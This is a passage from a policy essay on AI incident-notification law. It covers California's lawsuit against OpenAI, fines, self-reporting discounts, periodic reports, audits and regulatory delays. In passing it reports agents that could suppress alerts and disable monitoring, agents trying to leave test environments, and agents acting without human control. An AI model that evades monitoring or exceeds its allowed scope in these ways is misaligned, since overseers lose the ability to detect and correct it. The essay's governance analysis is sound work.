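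The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

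The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count misleading statements one by one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The complaint also asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost the company more than the penalties.

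Other lawsuits increase what developers could lose through unsafe conduct, but they don't punish developers for failing to inform a regulator. Florida sued OpenAI in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states had sued the company over harm to chatbot users before California filed its case, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not damages. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could still obtain internal documents that no regulator has seen.

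### What the calculation leaves out

A company's concern for its reputation can encourage notification, because customers may forgive an incident but not a cover-up. The same concern discourages it when a report is likely to become public. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a largely voluntary system, companies that offer information face greater scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Other developers may draw the same conclusion from California's lawsuit, although the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

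The calculation also applies only when a company knows what it is hiding. Anthropic missed its models' intrusions for up to three months, and no fine for late reporting could have made it report them before it found them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In such cases, a duty to search old test records would help more than a higher fine.

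Punishing honest mistakes can make companies cautious about saying anything that might turn out to be wrong. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A legislature could treat late notices similarly, with a warning for a first mistake and fines for companies that knew about the duty and ignored it.

People within a company have different incentives. An engineer who notices a problem does not pay the company's fine, but may worry about delaying a launch. Requiring a senior executive to sign each notification gives that executive a personal reason to ask whether it is complete. Even a small fine can help, because a compliance officer can tell colleagues that the law requires a report. Many companies will obey a clear and inexpensive duty without calculating their chances of being caught.

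### Duties that reward not looking

If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Reporting it would cost $20 million in delays and extra safeguards. The expected cost of assessing is then $7 million, $6 million of which comes from the duty to report. A company that skips the assessment pays nothing unless the danger causes harm later.

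SB 53's quarterly summaries have this weakness. The minimum requirements that Arnold and Llerena recommend would make skipping an assessment a violation. They could specify which capabilities to test, such as hacking, and the maximum time between tests.

A regulator could also require regular reports, even when there is nothing to report. Every quarter, each large developer would list the models its staff use, the assessments it has completed for each and any it has not done. The regulator would notice a missing list immediately, so the chance of detecting that violation would be close to 100 percent. A developer could still leave a model off the list, but it would then be making a false statement rather than saying nothing. Employees are also more likely to recognize a false list as a violation than a failure to report.

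### When a notice is due

Notice before deployment gives a regulator time to ask questions while the developer can still change its plans. It also covers a model that the developer never intends to release, if the duty starts with training or first internal use. But the developer knows least about the model at this stage. Its training plans may change, and a leaked notice could reveal them to competitors.

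Developers who notify regulators after deployment can report how people use the model and what has gone wrong, but some damage is irreversible by then, especially if the developer has published the weights. Internal use also complicates any rule based on a launch date. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiments to routine work, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment.

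New York's register of developers avoids part of this problem. A large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. Officials can therefore expect quarterly summaries from every registered company.

Periodic reports suit internal models because they do not depend on a launch date. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR and other evaluators that periodic reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. The objection is that a report can be out of date by the time it arrives, because internal models change often.

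Quarterly reports can also miss the whole period of internal use. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before release and reports every three months, there is a one-in-three chance that the model will reach the public before a periodic report mentions it. Monthly reports would close this gap but require three times as many filings. It would be better to combine a quarterly report on all models with a short notice when staff first use a much more capable model for real work.

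In the short notice, the developer would need to report only that the model exists, roughly how much compute it took to train, who is using it and whom to contact. Details could follow after testing, so the developer would not have to guess at results it doesn't have yet. It would also have fewer excuses for missing the deadline, because it would have fewer questions to answer.

After giving a first notice, a developer may never supply the details. California's complaint describes months of argument over what OpenAI had to give the state after its first disclosures. A law should therefore set a deadline for the full report and let the regulator demand the underlying records. Some developers would find this too burdensome during an emergency, so the regulator should be able to extend the deadline for the full report, but not for the first notice.

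### Protection for companies that report themselves

A developer that discovers its own violation will be more willing to report it if doing so reduces the penalty. Suppose the full fine is $600 million and a company that reports itself gets a 50 percent discount. Reporting costs $300 million for certain, while silence costs $600 million multiplied by the chance of detection. The company saves money by reporting only if that chance is above 50 percent. In general, if d is the discount, reporting pays when

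p > 1 − d

A 90 percent discount on the penalty makes reporting worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. If outsiders are very unlikely to discover an internal model, the discount has to be almost total.

A large discount for companies that report their own violations can leave deterrence almost unchanged. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows that a regulator can charge these companies slightly less than the expected fine for staying silent. If the full fine is $600 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected fine is $120 million, so the regulator would charge just under that. The violation costs the company almost the same on average as it would without the discount, and the regulator saves the expense of finding it.

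In practice, a regulator does not know the chance of detecting a violation, so it has to guess how much to reduce penalties for developers that report themselves. Competition authorities in the EU and the United States offer full immunity to the first cartel member to confess, which works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer acting alone has no fellow members to fear, but its employees and testing contractors can create similar pressure because they could report it first.

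The safest arrangement would be for the regulator to waive most of the fine for a late notice if the company sends it before the regulator asks and includes everything it knows. The waiver should not cover harm to other people or attempts to destroy evidence. Otherwise, a developer could deploy a dangerous model, wait to see whether anything went wrong and then gain immunity by sending a late notice.

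Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize reports, so that governments can learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. This would work for trends, such as how often agents try to leave their test environments. It would be less suitable for a serious incident, because the regulator needs to know which company to call.

### Confidentiality and sharing

Developers object much more strongly to publishing information than to giving it to an official in confidence. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires companies to publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 avoids some of this conflict by exempting incident reports, covered employees' reports and the summaries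 on internal use from public records requests.

Developers have less to gain from withholding a report if it will stay confidential, because competitors learn nothing from it. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator and the company. Arnold and Llerena argue that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, contributed a great deal to public understanding of the Hugging Face breach. A reasonable compromise is to keep technical details and business plans secret but publish the developer's name and the date of each notification. For an unreleased model, the regulator could delay publication for a few months.

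Sharing reports between authorities raises a similar conflict. Arnold and Llerena argue for sharing partly because most of the burden of a report is in preparing it, so sending it to another authority adds little work. But a developer will be more guarded if anything it tells a safety agency can be used in a prosecutor's lawsuit.

Legislators could let agencies share technical warnings freely while limiting how prosecutors use a report that a company files promptly and truthfully. Prosecutors could still investigate the same events using evidence from other sources, and could use the report if it was false. This limit would make some cases harder to prove, but earlier warnings would justify it except when people have been killed or seriously injured.

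### Independent audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York gives its officials an independent way to check the summaries they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a system that trusts companies to design their own safety practices but lets government bodies verify their claims. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen the organizations that carry out evaluations and assessments.

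An auditor can look for unreported models by comparing a company's list of models with its computing records and employees' access rights. Suppose an audit had a 60 percent chance of finding an unreported model. Adding it to the three independent channels from the first example would raise the total chance of detection from 48.8 percent to about 80 percent. For an internal model that the other channels would miss, the chance would rise from zero to 60 percent. A $1 million fine would still not outweigh a $10 million gain, so legislators need to raise the fine as well.

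The main weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there, and it failed to stop accounting fraud that destroyed both firms. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public body to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. AI auditors need similar rules, and there are still few qualified people without ties to a leading developer.

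An audit can also become a check of paperwork. If an auditor asks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends legal protections, called safe harbors, for outside evaluators who test models in good faith. Their tests would give the public evidence that the developer does not pay for.

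### Who can change the triggers

Any fixed trigger will eventually cover the wrong models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric a trigger uses, not just adjust its threshold. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California State Assembly. Under the final law, a state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

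Arnold and Llerena favor giving agencies narrow powers to revise what companies must report. An agency could add a new type of incident within months. It could also define vague terms, such as using a model "extensively internally". Clearer definitions would help companies as much as regulators.

One argument against letting an agency revise developers' duties is that companies cannot plan if the duties change frequently. Another is that an agency may act with less public debate than a legislature. A new administration could also weaken the notification triggers without a vote. Legislators can limit these risks by keeping the basic duty and the maximum fines in the law, while letting the agency change thresholds and reporting forms after a public consultation.

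### Delays and other costs

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research center GovAI, provides the best evidence on whether regulation keeps models off the market. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

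Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of 375 releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. The study tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, or 82 percent. The 68 cases evidently count the EU and the UK separately, since the two percentages add up to about 67 releases. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

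Most of the regulatory delays concerned data protection law, especially the use of personal data for training, rather than any duty to notify an authority of a model. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release, but its rules on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers.

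The reasons for the delays are uncertain because companies do not always explain them, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it. The average also hides large differences. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. Of the models that ranked highest in their time, only Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU late. It arrived in the web app 71 days after its American release, but developers could use it through the API from the start.

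A notification duty is less likely to delay releases if the authority publishes clear guidance before the duty starts and lets developers proceed without waiting for a reply. The UK and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delayed model releases. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules applied to language models. Delays became less common over time, possibly because regulators had clarified the rules. GovAI's study found no delay to a publicly released model in either market in the first five months of 2026.

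A large developer should be able to afford the paperwork. If four employees each spent two weeks on every quarterly report, at $8,000 per person per week, the company would spend $256,000 a year, or about 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. The same work could seriously burden a small laboratory, which is a good reason to ask it only for the short notice.
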